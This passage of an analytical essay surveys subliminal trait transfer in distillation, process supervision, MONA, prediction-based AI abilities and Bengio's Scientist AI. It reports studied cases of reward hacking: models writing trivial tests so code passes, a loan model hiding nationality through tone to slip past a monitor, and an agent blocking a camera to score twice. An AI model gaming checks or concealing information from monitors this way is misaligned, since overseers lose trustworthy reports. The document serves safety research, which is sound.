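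Filtering a teacher's outputs may not be enough to keep its unwanted traits out of the student. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they named subliminal learning. They gave a teacher model a trait, such as a love of owls, and had it produce unrelated data such as lists of numbers. They then removed anything that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a student on the rest, but the student often acquired the trait anyway. Some of their teachers were misaligned, and the misalignment could also pass to the student.

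van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the animal experiment and extended it. Each teacher wrote 30,000 number sequences, of which 10,000 went to the student. A control student learned from the same model without the instruction to love anything. The effect appeared clearly in Qwen2.5-7B, more weakly in Gemma3-4B and hardly at all in Ministral 8B. It could be enormous: one control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, and the student of a Trump-loving teacher did so in about 78%. But Qwen students of teachers that loved elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did. A simple classifier could barely tell the panda-loving teacher's numbers from ordinary ones, so a developer would have little chance of spotting the trait by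 inspecting the data.

Ordinary prose can also pass on traits. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a teacher paraphrased text faithfully, and two of five traits still passed strongly to the student despite heavy filtering. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) adds that a student may become more likely to show related traits, which a test for the teacher's own trait would miss. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), each student taught the next, and a trait that reached the first student faded only slowly.

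The original finding held only when teacher and student started from the same base model. A plausible reason is that two copies of a network respond to small changes in similar ways, so an update that brings the student's numbers closer to the teacher's may also bring the rest of its behaviour closer. The same numbers needn't have that effect in a different network.

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) tested whether a trait can pass from one model to another through scores alone. They had student models write made-up syllables or numbers, had a judge model with a favourite animal score the output, and trained the students on those scores with GRPO. Of 46 valid combinations of models, animals and methods, 17 showed a clear transfer. The shifts were mostly tiny, often too small to change which animal a student named. They detected no transfer when the judge came from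 a different model family than the student. They also cite work in which on-policy distillation passed on a misaligned teacher's trait.

We don't yet know how general these results are. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues in its title that the effect comes from LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Van der Weijden and colleagues used LoRA, so their reproduction doesn't rule that out. Most of these experiments also create the trait with a system prompt. A tendency to seek resources that developed over a long training run may transfer differently from a love of owls that comes from one sentence of instructions, and none of these experiments tested traits that developed through long training.

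The shared-base condition still affects how developers set up distillation. In the *MOPD* experiments, training was stable when the teachers had the same origin as the student. Replacing the mathematics teacher with a stronger outside model made training unstable, and in one version the student's score on AIME 2025 fell to about 1%. So on-policy distillation works best when teacher and student share an origin, which is also when hidden traits pass most easily. Training on a teacher's text is less restrictive. The Qwen model trained on R1's text gained most of R1's skill even though the two have different bases. On current evidence, training on text from a teacher with a different base is the kind of distillation least likely to pass on hidden traits, though the student would still copy any bad behaviour that the developer failed to filter out of the text.

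## Can judging the steps replace rewarding the result?

A student model can copy a teacher model's ability, but something has to produce the first good teacher. Process supervision, which judges a model's steps instead of its results, might do this. If it could make a model far more capable than the people judging it, premise 2 of the argument would be false.

People use the term for three quite different methods:

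- A person reads each step and marks it as right or wrong.
- A program continues from each step several times and scores the step by how often the continuations reach the correct answer.
- An overseer approves a step because they expect it to help, without waiting to see whether it does.

Scoring by continuations is outcome-based training in smaller portions, so only hand marking and approval could count against premise 2.

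### Marking the steps by hand

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems with whole-number answers. One copy of a 70-billion-parameter model learned to imitate people's worked solutions. The paper counts this as process-based because it supervises every step. Another copy went through rejection fine-tuning on its own attempts.

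When each model gave its most common answer out of 96 attempts, the imitator got 22.3% of the problems wrong and the outcome-trained model 23.5%. The reasoning differed more, with human raters finding a mistake in 11.4% of the imitator's solutions that had correct answers and 19.8% of the outcome-trained model's, although the raters disagreed a lot. One flawed solution calculated that a man uses 6 face masks a day, included the line "there are 2 days in a day", and multiplied 6 by 2 to get the correct number for two days.

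Uesato and colleagues also trained a judge, a model that scores other models' solutions, using only labels of whether the final answer was right. Its scores matched those labels 77% of the time, but matched human labels of the steps 85% of the time, apparently because it found spotting a bad step easier than working out the answer. Training the model with this judge's scores, instead of directly on correct answers, cut the share of flawed solutions from 12.4% to 5.5%. In grade-school maths, rewarding answers can therefore indirectly reward good reasoning. They warn that this may not hold in other settings, such as those where a model can raise users' reported satisfaction by manipulating them.

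Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, repeated the comparison at OpenAI with GPT-4 and the harder MATH problems. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, and a judge was trained to predict the labels. It scores a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is right, so ten steps at 95% each give about 60%. Picking the highest-scoring of 1,860 generated solutions per problem solved 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 newer exam questions, the step judge's picks were right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a judge trained on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote. The two judges were trained on different data, but step labels also did better in a controlled comparison with smaller models.

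This shows that step labels produce better judges. But Lightman and colleagues deliberately didn't use the judge to train the model that wrote the solutions, so the judge could only choose among solutions the model could already write. The result therefore doesn't show that step labels can create new abilities.

Results also influenced the labels. Lightman's labellers saw the correct final answers, and most of the solutions they received were convincing but ended in a wrong answer. Uesato's raters had a full reference solution. Labellers can't have this kind of help with a problem that nobody has solved.

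### What a correct answer leaves unsupervised

The face mask solution reached a correct answer despite a broken step. Sometimes the written reasoning hardly affects the answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026), Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues trained small language models with RLVR on 40 tasks, many of them puzzles, and measured two properties of the models' reasoning.

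The test for causal importance cuts the reasoning off at each token and makes the model answer immediately. If the model's final answer is already as likely after the first few words as after the whole text, the rest of the reasoning contributed nothing. The test for sufficiency deletes the answer from the reasoning and has a second model work it out from what remains, once with the original question and once without. If both attempts give the same answer, the reasoning contains enough information without the question.

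During training of a three-billion-parameter Qwen model, causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and sufficiency fell on 17. On tasks where both ended up very low, training the model to answer directly worked about as well as training it to reason first. On the others, reasoning raised accuracy by about 18 percentage points.

The model could do many of these tasks without written reasoning, and the reward gave it no incentive to write anything useful, so it wasn't necessarily hiding anything. The problem was fairly easy to fix. On eight of the worst tasks, fine-tuning on 64 reasoning traces from a stronger model before RLVR greatly improved both properties. Adding a reward for either property also worked, without lowering accuracy.

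But the result also raises a concern about process supervision. If a model has computed its answer before it starts writing, a judge who approves every written step has supervised very little of what produced the answer.

### Scoring a step by where it leads

Hand labels are expensive, so Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced the labellers with sampling in *Math-Shepherd*. A second model completes the solution eight times from each step. The step's soft score is the share of completions that reach the correct answer, so three out of eight gives 0.375. Its hard label is 1 if any completion is correct and 0 otherwise. They trained their judge on the hard labels, which are lenient, since a step whose completions succeed only 10% of the time still has a 57% chance of getting a 1.

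They then used the judge's scores as rewards. The table shows the percentage of problems that Mistral-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, solved after each kind of training.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None of the methods below | 77.9 | 28.6 |
| Rejection fine-tuning | 79.0 | 29.9 |
| Reinforcement learning with one score per solution | 81.8 | 31.3 |
| Reinforcement learning with a score for each step | 84.1 | 33.0 |

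Scoring each step helped, but the score only estimates the chance of reaching the right answer, much as AlphaZero's network estimates the result of a game from a position. The method doesn't check whether a step is true, so an invalid shortcut that usually produces the right number gets a high score.

Developers may have little choice but to rely on outcomes when training agents that take actions. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that the correctness of an individual action is less clear-cut than in mathematics, and that developers have to estimate it from eventual outcomes.

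DeepSeek tried step rewards while developing R1 and dropped them for three reasons. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a single step. It is also hard to tell whether a step is right, because automatic labels weren't good enough and human labels don't scale. Finally, a model trained against a learned judge learns to exploit it, and retraining the judge takes resources and complicates the process. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a finding that existing step judges typically fail on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH.

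Labels can also come from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses such labels to train a judge that reads proofs in ordinary language. The labels don't require a human opinion or a known final answer, but they are only available for reasoning that someone can translate into Lean.

### Grading whole proofs

DeepSeek later returned to judging reasoning, this time by grading complete proofs. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, argue that a correct answer doesn't guarantee correct reasoning, and that many theorems have no numerical answer to check anyway. Their method works like this:

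1. Mathematicians grade proofs written by a model. A rigorous proof gets 1, a mostly sound one 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one 0.
2. A verifier model learns to list a proof's flaws and predict its grade. Its reward falls as its prediction moves away from the mathematicians' grade.
3. The verifier could predict the right grade while inventing flaws, so another model, trained on mathematicians' ratings of such critiques, checks whether the flaws are real.
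4. A generator model writes a proof and a critique of its own proof, and the other two models score both.

Ignoring a check on the format, the generator's reward is

0.76 × (grade of the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of its own grade) × (quality of its critique)

A generator that writes a worthless proof and rates it perfect gets no reward. If it describes the proof's flaws accurately, it gets up to 0.24, and for a sound proof with an accurate critique it gets 1. Rewarding honest critiques was necessary because the generator had tended to rate its flawed proofs as correct.

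As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to find, so the researchers ran the verifier many times on each proof and counted a flaw as real when most of the checks confirmed it. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels completely replaced the mathematicians' labels.

The finished model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate math competition in which the best human score was 90. It also solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Mathematicians graded the proofs. The model made far more attempts than any contestant could, starting with 64 proofs per problem and revising the best ones for up to 16 rounds.

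This is good evidence that judging reasoning can take a model past the best human on a task, since the reward didn't depend on matching an answer key, but not that the whole process can do without outcome-based training. The mathematicians first graded proofs from an existing DeepSeek reasoning model, and the verifier and generator both started from a model already fine-tuned on reasoning data. Because the whole proof gets a single grade, training also reinforces any trick that fooled the verifier.

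### Approval without consequences

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a method that removes this kind of incentive across steps. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours the action that maximises

reward now + expected rewards from all later steps

MONA favours the action that maximises

reward now + the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later

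In training, the overseer scores each of the model's actions without seeing what it leads to. An update then makes that action more or less likely based on the score and any immediate reward. Rewards for later actions don't affect this update. The model can still learn long plans, but only because the overseer expects each step to help.

Suppose a model first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. An overseer scores the tests, and the program's score is the share of the tests it passes.

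| Tests the model writes | Overseer's score for the tests | Program's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Trivial | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the model to write trivial tests because they lead to the higher total. MONA compares only the 0.9 for thorough tests with the 0.8 for trivial ones, so it trains the model to write thorough tests. This works even if the overseer doesn't notice the scheme, but if the overseer preferred trivial tests, MONA would train the model to write those instead.

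Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward that its action can affect. Under MONA, it has an incentive to control only the current state, the immediate reward and the overseer's approval. This matters for instrumental drives because resources and influence are mostly useful later. However, the agent still has a reason to impress or mislead the overseer at the current step.

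The MONA paper compares MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, scoring both the same way. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests and then code, and the tests were scored on whether they were correct but not on how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model wrote simple tests and code that passed them, but the code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. With MONA, it earned less measured reward but wrote better code.

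In the second environment, a model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve the loan based on the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision and cash flow did so only 70% of the time. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored higher than is possible without using nationality, though a monitor found almost no mention of it. The model had conveyed nationality through tone, describing a Welsh applicant's finances fairly neutrally and an English applicant's identical finances as a concern. The MONA model got about the best score possible without nationality, and changing the applicant's nationality didn't affect its performance.

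The third environment was a simple grid in which an agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole. The game ended when a camera detected the box going in, so an agent that blocked the camera could score twice. Agents trained to look far enough ahead learned to block it, but the MONA agent didn't.

A variation on the loan task shows why the overseer must not use observed consequences. The researchers had a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision from each rewritten application, then used the resulting reward as the application's score. The model began covertly including the nationality again. *Math-Shepherd* scores steps in essentially the same way, by letting another model finish the task, so its scores would not provide MONA's protection.

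These are small, artificial tests, and the two with language models have only two steps. MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that fit into a single step, such as hard-coding the expected outputs. A model that already has its own aims might still pursue a longer scheme, even though the training doesn't reward it.

### What the overseer can't recognise

The main objection to approval is that an overseer can't reward a good step without recognising it, which is also the problem with Silver and Sutton's unbaked recipe. In 2016, the 37th move of AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players, who later understood that it was brilliant. Suppose such a move gives a 70% chance of winning and the obvious move gives 55%, but the overseer estimates 40% for the strange move. Training with MONA would then favour the obvious move, and the mistake would go uncorrected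 because the training never uses the game's result. Farquhar and colleagues agree that the 37th move would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn with MONA. They don't recommend the method for current systems, whose failures developers can still mostly detect and fix.

So the agent's performance still has a ceiling, but it is higher than the one for faithful imitation, because people can recognise good actions they wouldn't have thought of. Farquhar and colleagues prove a version of this. Let Q(s, a) be the average total reward if the agent takes action a in situation s and a human expert chooses every action after that. If the overseer knows Q exactly and an agent trained with MONA always picks the action with the highest Q, the agent does at least as well as the expert from every situation. It can do much better if, for example, the expert usually plays the first decent chess move that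 comes to mind but could rank the moves correctly if somebody listed them.

The proof assumes perfect forecasts, but a real overseer has to learn to forecast. If overseers study how earlier agents' plans turned out, those results influence the training, though only in a form that a person has understood. Farquhar and colleagues also suggest asking a research team or a prediction market, and AI assistants could help, as in Christiano's amplification proposal. Better forecasters let the agent learn more strategies, but they can also bring the schemes back. In the loan task, traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality and correctly forecast a high score, and the overseer would then reward the trick without understanding it.

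How much the ceiling matters depends on whether checking work is easier than producing it. Farquhar and colleagues think evaluating a plan is generally easier than coming up with it and carrying it out. This is clearly true of written proofs, because a complete proof contains everything a competent reader needs to check it. But language models don't automatically learn to check proofs. Shao and colleagues found that models trained on final answers often accept proofs with obvious gaps, and the researchers had to train their verifier separately.

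Judging an unfinished proof is harder, because a step can be correct and still lead nowhere. When Lightman and colleagues first collected labels one step at a time, their labellers often got stuck in endless series of reasonable steps that made hardly any progress. Grading complete proofs avoids this problem, since nobody has to predict whether a step will be useful.

In many other tasks, the steps are harder to judge than the result. Uesato and colleagues give the example of laying out a computer chip. Measuring the chip's area and power consumption is fairly simple, but judging each decision in the layout takes detailed expert knowledge. A company's profit is also much easier to measure than the quality of the hundreds of decisions behind it. Training on approval instead of results is likely to reduce performance most in tasks like these, where results are also easiest to reward.

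## Which superhuman abilities could arise without outcome-based training?

Training on approval is limited by people's ability to recognise each good step. That limit doesn't apply when the right answers are already known. Biologists have measured the shapes of many proteins, and weather services can look up what happened the day after any date in their records. A model that learns to match such answers isn't copying people, so human ability doesn't limit how good it can get. It also gets no reward for acting, so this training is neither imitation nor outcome-based.

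### Learning from nature's answers

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids. Its developers trained it mainly on about 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured. For each protein, the network received the sequence, along with similar sequences from other organisms, and predicted where the atoms would be. Training then adjusted the weights to reduce the distance between these positions and the measured ones. In 2020, at a contest that uses unpublished structures, AlphaFold 2 reached a median score of 92.4 out of 100, which is roughly the accuracy of laboratory methods. No human expert can do anything similar by studying a sequence. (Part of the training set consisted of the network's own most confident predictions, so not quite all of its answers came from nature.)

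GraphCast, also from DeepMind, learned from records of the world's weather between 1979 and 2017. It takes the current weather and the weather six hours earlier, predicts the next six hours, and feeds its prediction back in to forecast further ahead. In tests published in 2023, it beat the leading conventional forecasting system, a physics simulation that people had spent decades improving, on 90% of 1,380 measures. But its training records came partly from such a simulation, which weather services use to fill the gaps between measurements.

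The difference from an open-world reward is easy to state mathematically. AlphaFold's training minimises

error(f(x), y)

where f(x) is the network's prediction for protein x and y is a measurement from before training began. Training with an open-world reward maximises the average of

r(a, s(a))

where a is an action and s(a) is the state of the world after it. A system can raise this reward by changing the world, but nothing AlphaFold predicts can change y.

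Training on checked answers falls in between. The answer key is fixed, but a model that reasons in text or uses tools does many things before it answers, and the reward strengthens all of them. If the model only outputs a number, the distinction nearly disappears. Suppose it assigns an event probability p, the true probability is q, and the penalty is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between p and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). The average penalty is then (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest at p = q whether the developer uses supervised or reinforcement learning.

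Records of the past are less useful for deciding what to do. Doctors use ventilators for the sickest people, so a model trained on hospital records would learn that patients on ventilators die more often than others. It couldn't validly conclude from this that removing the ventilators would save lives. To learn the effect of an action, a model needs either an understanding of the causes or data from trials, and somebody has to decide which trials to run.

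### Where prediction already beats people

A language model knows more subjects than anyone whose text it learned from, for the reasons Abreu and colleagues studied, and it reads and writes faster than people because it runs on fast hardware. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that imitation could go further. Millions of copies of an imitator could exchange information much faster than people can talk, and they could use search programs of the kind that made AlphaGo strong. They think the copies alone might be enough to surpass human capabilities, but they don't test this, and the copies would also have to work well together.

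Predicting text is the clearest case. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), Shlegeris and colleagues had people guess how passages continue. The people did worse than even relatively small models such as GPT-3 Ada, which had only been pretrained. This is superhuman performance on a single task, the one the models were trained on.

Predicting the results of experiments is much more useful. Luo and colleagues built a test called BrainBench for *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024). Each question shows two versions of an abstract from a recent neuroscience paper, one with the real finding and one with an altered finding. The human experts chose the version they thought was real. For a language model, the researchers calculated the perplexity of each version,

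exp(−(1/N) Σ log pₙ)

where pₙ is the probability the model gives to the nth of N tokens. The version with the lower perplexity counts as the model's choice. An example in *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), a follow-up study, has perplexities of 1.459 and 2.173. This means the model gave a typical token a probability of about 69% in the first version and 46% in the second, so it chose the first fairly confidently.

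The models averaged about 81% on BrainBench and the experts about 63%, while guessing would score 50%. Base models did better than the versions tuned for chat, so the ability probably came from pretraining. BrainGPT, a model that Luo and colleagues trained further on neuroscience papers, did better still.

It is less clear what the models had learned. In the follow-up study, models trained on scientific text written backwards also did very well, which suggests that they weren't copying the way a scientist reads and reasons. They may have learned regularities in how brains behave or in how neuroscientists write about them, and a choice between two abstracts can't fully separate these. Choosing the real result from two options is also much easier than predicting the outcome of an experiment nobody has described.

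In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on pairs of research ideas, labelled by which idea had worked better in experiments. Combined with a system that looked up papers, the model picked the better of two language-processing ideas 64.4% of the time, compared with 48.9% for human experts. OpenAI's o3, which had gone through much more training on checked answers, did no better than chance on the wider test. The fine-tuned model had an obvious advantage because only it had practised the task, but that practice was supervised learning.

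Humans and models are closer in skill at forecasting world events. In October 2025, on the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench, superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) had a Brier score of 0.081 (lower is better), and the best model, GPT-4.5, had 0.101. The institute projected that models would catch up around late 2026. OpenAI had built GPT-4.5 mainly by scaling up pretraining, and it scored better than models with more training on checked answers. A developer could also train a forecasting model on any number of past questions, as long as its other training data didn't give away the answers.

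### Searching with a checker

A fixed model can also get past human results if a program scores its attempts while it runs. DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) did this for problems in mathematics and computer science:

1. A language model receives two programs from earlier rounds and writes a new one, trying to improve on them.
2. A checker runs the new program and scores the result.
3. Programs that work go into a database, and better ones are more likely to appear in later prompts.

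One of the problems was to find large cap sets, which are sets of points on a grid with three values per dimension where no three points lie on a line. In eight dimensions, the largest known cap set had 496 points until FunSearch found one with 512. The search took on the order of a million attempts, and the model's weights never changed. The researchers reported that the choice of language model mattered little, as long as it had been trained on enough code.

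AlphaEvolve, DeepMind's 2025 successor to FunSearch, used stronger Gemini models and could change much larger programs. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, while the standard recursive method from 1969 takes 49. Gemini had received outcome-based training, so AlphaEvolve is a less clear example than FunSearch of a superhuman ability arising without it.

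FunSearch supports a broad version of premise 2, since it went beyond human results by trying programs and keeping those that scored well. But it is evidence against the claim that this requires outcome-based training, because it used the scores only to select programs, not to train the model. The method needs an automatic and fairly quick score, so it won't work for most business decisions or much of science.

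### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematics has such a score, and AI made rapid progress in it in 2026. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems from the institute Epoch AI. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* In October, with *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors.

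OpenAI had also claimed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns how fluids flow. The company reportedly spent millions of dollars and used 10,000 agents (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster said that OpenAI's solution took the same approach he and a colleague had been following with AI tools. OpenAI strongly denies accusations that it used unpublished research that mathematicians had shared with its tools.

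The colleague was Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. On 20 November 2026 he announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had developed the proof with an internal version of Anthropic's model Claude. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its main library certified it the next day. The proof has about 17 million lines and, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), took about six weeks. Alpöge chose which approaches to pursue, and Claude proposed and developed arguments, some of them beyond his command of the subject. He doesn't yet understand the whole proof. In August, ETV Bharat notes, Anthropic had said it didn't expect Claude's methods to lead to a proof.

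This is superhuman performance on at least one task, because mathematicians had failed at it for over 160 years. It isn't open-ended discovery, since a person directed the work, and it doesn't show that outcome-based training was necessary. Models like these are trained partly on outcomes, but they also benefit from enormous pretraining, many parallel attempts and a proof checker. Isolating the effect of outcome-based training would require giving the base model the same number of attempts, the same checker and the same mathematician. None of these results included that comparison.

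Checking each step with Lean could greatly reduce the number of tries needed. The base model that gets each of twenty steps right only 10% of the time would need about 10²⁰ tries at the whole proof, but only about 200 tries at single steps if Lean checked every step and the model retried only the failed ones. However, a valid step isn't always useful, and outcome-based training probably helps most with choosing a promising direction and persisting through a long session. The only known way to get these results so far includes outcome-based training, and nobody knows whether it is necessary.

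### Persuasion, projects and discovery

AI systems can already persuade better than experts. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI beat debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Imitation might explain much of this ability, because human text contains a huge amount of persuasion and a model can combine it with instant recall of relevant facts. Training on human approval could also contribute, since it rewards answers that people like. Training directly on donations, an open-world reward, would presumably make a model more persuasive, but that doesn't mean such training is needed to surpass humans.

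No comparable demonstration exists of AI outperforming the best people at long projects, such as running a company for years. Records of past companies have the same problem as the hospital records, because successful founders differ from unsuccessful ones in many ways besides their decisions. A system could learn how businesses work from such records and plan with that knowledge, but we don't know whether it could plan well enough without practising and seeing the results.

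The case that outcome-based training is necessary is strongest for open-ended discovery. Past measurements of nature don't answer the new questions that come up in a new field, so something has to choose what to measure next and which ideas to keep, as in Byrnes's sealed box.

| Ability | Best evidence of above-human performance | How the system was trained | Was outcome-based training necessary? |
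|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth and speed | More subjects than any one person, at far greater speed | Imitation of human text | No |
| Predicting text | Small models beat people at guessing the next token | Pretraining | No |
| Predicting experimental results | About 81% on BrainBench, against 63% for experts | Pretraining, with some further training on papers | No |
| Forecasting events | None on ForecastBench in October 2025, but models were close behind superforecasters | Mainly pretraining, then human feedback | Unknown, but probably not |
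| Scientific prediction | AlphaFold 2 on proteins, GraphCast on weather | Supervised learning from measurements and weather records | No |
| Search with a checker | FunSearch's cap set of 512 points | A fixed language model, with a program scoring its attempts | No, but the search selected by results |
| Competition mathematics | DeepSeekMath-V2's 118 out of 120 on the Putnam, where the best human got 90 | Pretraining, then reinforcement learning on graded proofs | Used on earlier models in the pipeline; necessity unknown |
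| Research mathematics | The proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Pretraining and further training partly on outcomes, plus a proof checker and human direction | Used; necessity unknown |
| Persuasion | Wins against debate champions and canvassers | Pretraining and further training of several kinds | Unknown |
| Long projects in the world | No clear case | Increasingly, reinforcement learning in environments | Unknown |
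| Open-ended discovery | No clear case | No system does this yet | Unknown, with the strongest argument for yes |

The abilities marked "no" in the last column are mostly forms of prediction, which raises the question of how much of the rest a good enough predictor could provide.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, has proposed building such a predictor on purpose. Scientist AI, as Bengio and colleagues described it in 2025, would have two parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the available data. An inference machine, which is a neural network, then estimates the probability that an answer Y to a question X is true:

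P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(Y | X, T) × P(T | D)

The sum runs over theories T, and D is the data. A theory gets more weight, P(T | D), if it is simple and predicts the data well. Suppose one theory has a weight of 80% and implies a 10% chance that a new drug is harmful, and another has a weight of 20% and implies a 90% chance. The overall chance of harm is then 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 90% = 26%. Using only the theory with the most weight would give 10%.

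Scientist AI is designed to treat human text as evidence. If somebody wrote that AI will never surpass humans, the data record that a person wrote this, and the system estimates separately whether the claim is true. It is supposed to learn what explains why people say things, whereas a language model mostly learns what they would say next. The system also keeps no memory between questions. Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, the ability to affect the world, and goals, so they try to remove the goals and restrict the ability to act.

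Whether Bengio and colleagues' proposal would avoid outcome-based training depends on how broadly one defines the term. They suggest finding good theories with generative flow networks, which learn to produce each object with a probability proportional to its reward. A theory's reward would depend on how simple it is and how well it fits the data. Training would therefore strengthen whatever led to high-scoring theories, much as RLVR strengthens whatever led to high-scoring answers. But the data are fixed, and the system can't improve its score by acting in the world.

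The method also shares a problem with reinforcement learning, which is that training can't strengthen the right theory if the network never proposes it. Bengio and colleagues admit this and compare it to looking for mountains with only an altimeter. They propose to partly address it by giving the system every theory that human scientists have already proposed. This would help the system match human science, but it wouldn't supply the new theories needed to go further.

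### Keeping the predictor disinterested

A system can gain something like a goal if its predictions affect what happens. Suppose a bank's customers read a public forecast of the chance of a bank run. If the forecast is 10%, they stay calm and the chance really is 10%. If it is 99%, they panic and the chance really is 99%. Both forecasts are accurate, but the second has a lower average Brier penalty (0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, compared with 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09). If training scored the system on what happened after it published its forecasts, it would learn to forecast a run, because the outcome is more certain when customers panic.

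*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) rules out outcome-based training. It requires consequence-invariance, which means that updates depend only on a fixed dataset and the system's starting assumptions, never on the effects of its published answers. Training rewards only the explanatory power of the system's hypotheses, according to *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a press release from LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded to build the system. Developers may add later events to the data for a future version, but they may not choose between versions based on how well things went after release, for example by dropping a version because its answers lost customers.

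This still leaves two accurate forecasts for the bank. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out that in this design the scaffold, the ordinary code around the predictor, chooses between them. It must follow written rules that people can audit. It also withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the odds of harm by more than a set amount.

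The 2026 paper offers a mathematical argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor anyway:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, before training favours some predictors over others. C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000. The inequality follows almost directly from the definitions of C and R, so its usefulness depends on how large they are, and nobody has measured either for a real system. Bengio and colleagues argue that both should be small, because serious harm would require the predictor to rate many different dangerous actions as safe in a coordinated way, and training never rewards that coordination. Their argument doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes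 or from people who misuse an honest predictor.

### Choosing experiments and plans

A scientist also has to decide what to do next, and this is where optimisation could return. The 2025 design scores a possible experiment by how much its result should reduce uncertainty about the theories:

gain = H(T) − average of H(T | result)

where H measures uncertainty in bits. Suppose two theories are equally likely. An experiment that comes out positive 90% of the time under one theory and 10% under the other gains 0.53 bits on average. If the figures are 60% and 40%, it gains only 0.03. Another network learns to propose experiments with high scores, using results that the system has simulated.

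The objection is that this network is still an optimiser, even though its target is knowledge. Omohundro's argument about the chess robot also applies to science, because better instruments, larger budgets and more computers help reduce uncertainty in nearly every field. A system could also get informative-looking results by tampering with the equipment. Bengio and colleagues raise the tampering problem themselves. They would exclude such actions from the experiments under consideration, have the system treat its own computations as outside the imagined world, and use a second copy of the predictor to reject dangerous or unethical proposals. People could carry out the remaining experiments.

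This reply works fairly well for single experiments. The score is a prediction, so training doesn't reward the network for its actual effects, and a laboratory can refuse a request for a larger budget. A research programme that lasts for years is a harder case. The value of each experiment depends on what it makes possible later, so somebody has to compare whole plans, and a plan that begins by acquiring resources may well score highest.

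Bengio and colleagues concede that asking the system for plans could bring back the risks of instrumental goals, even without a formal reward. A plan that seems very likely to succeed may be the kind a reward-maximising agent would choose, and a goal that conflicts with the safety rules encourages plans that exploit loopholes. They propose asking the system about imagined worlds in which its output has no effect, and checking every proposed action for harm. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a scaffold that proposes installing a software patch while the predictor forecasts the consequences, with independent verification and operational controls applied to both.

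The goals and planning are then in the scaffold, where people can at least inspect them. But this only moves the optimisation to another part of the system. The scaffold would still be a consequentialist by the standard of *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*. Bengio and colleagues say that their 2026 safety argument doesn't cover agents that people build on top of the predictor.

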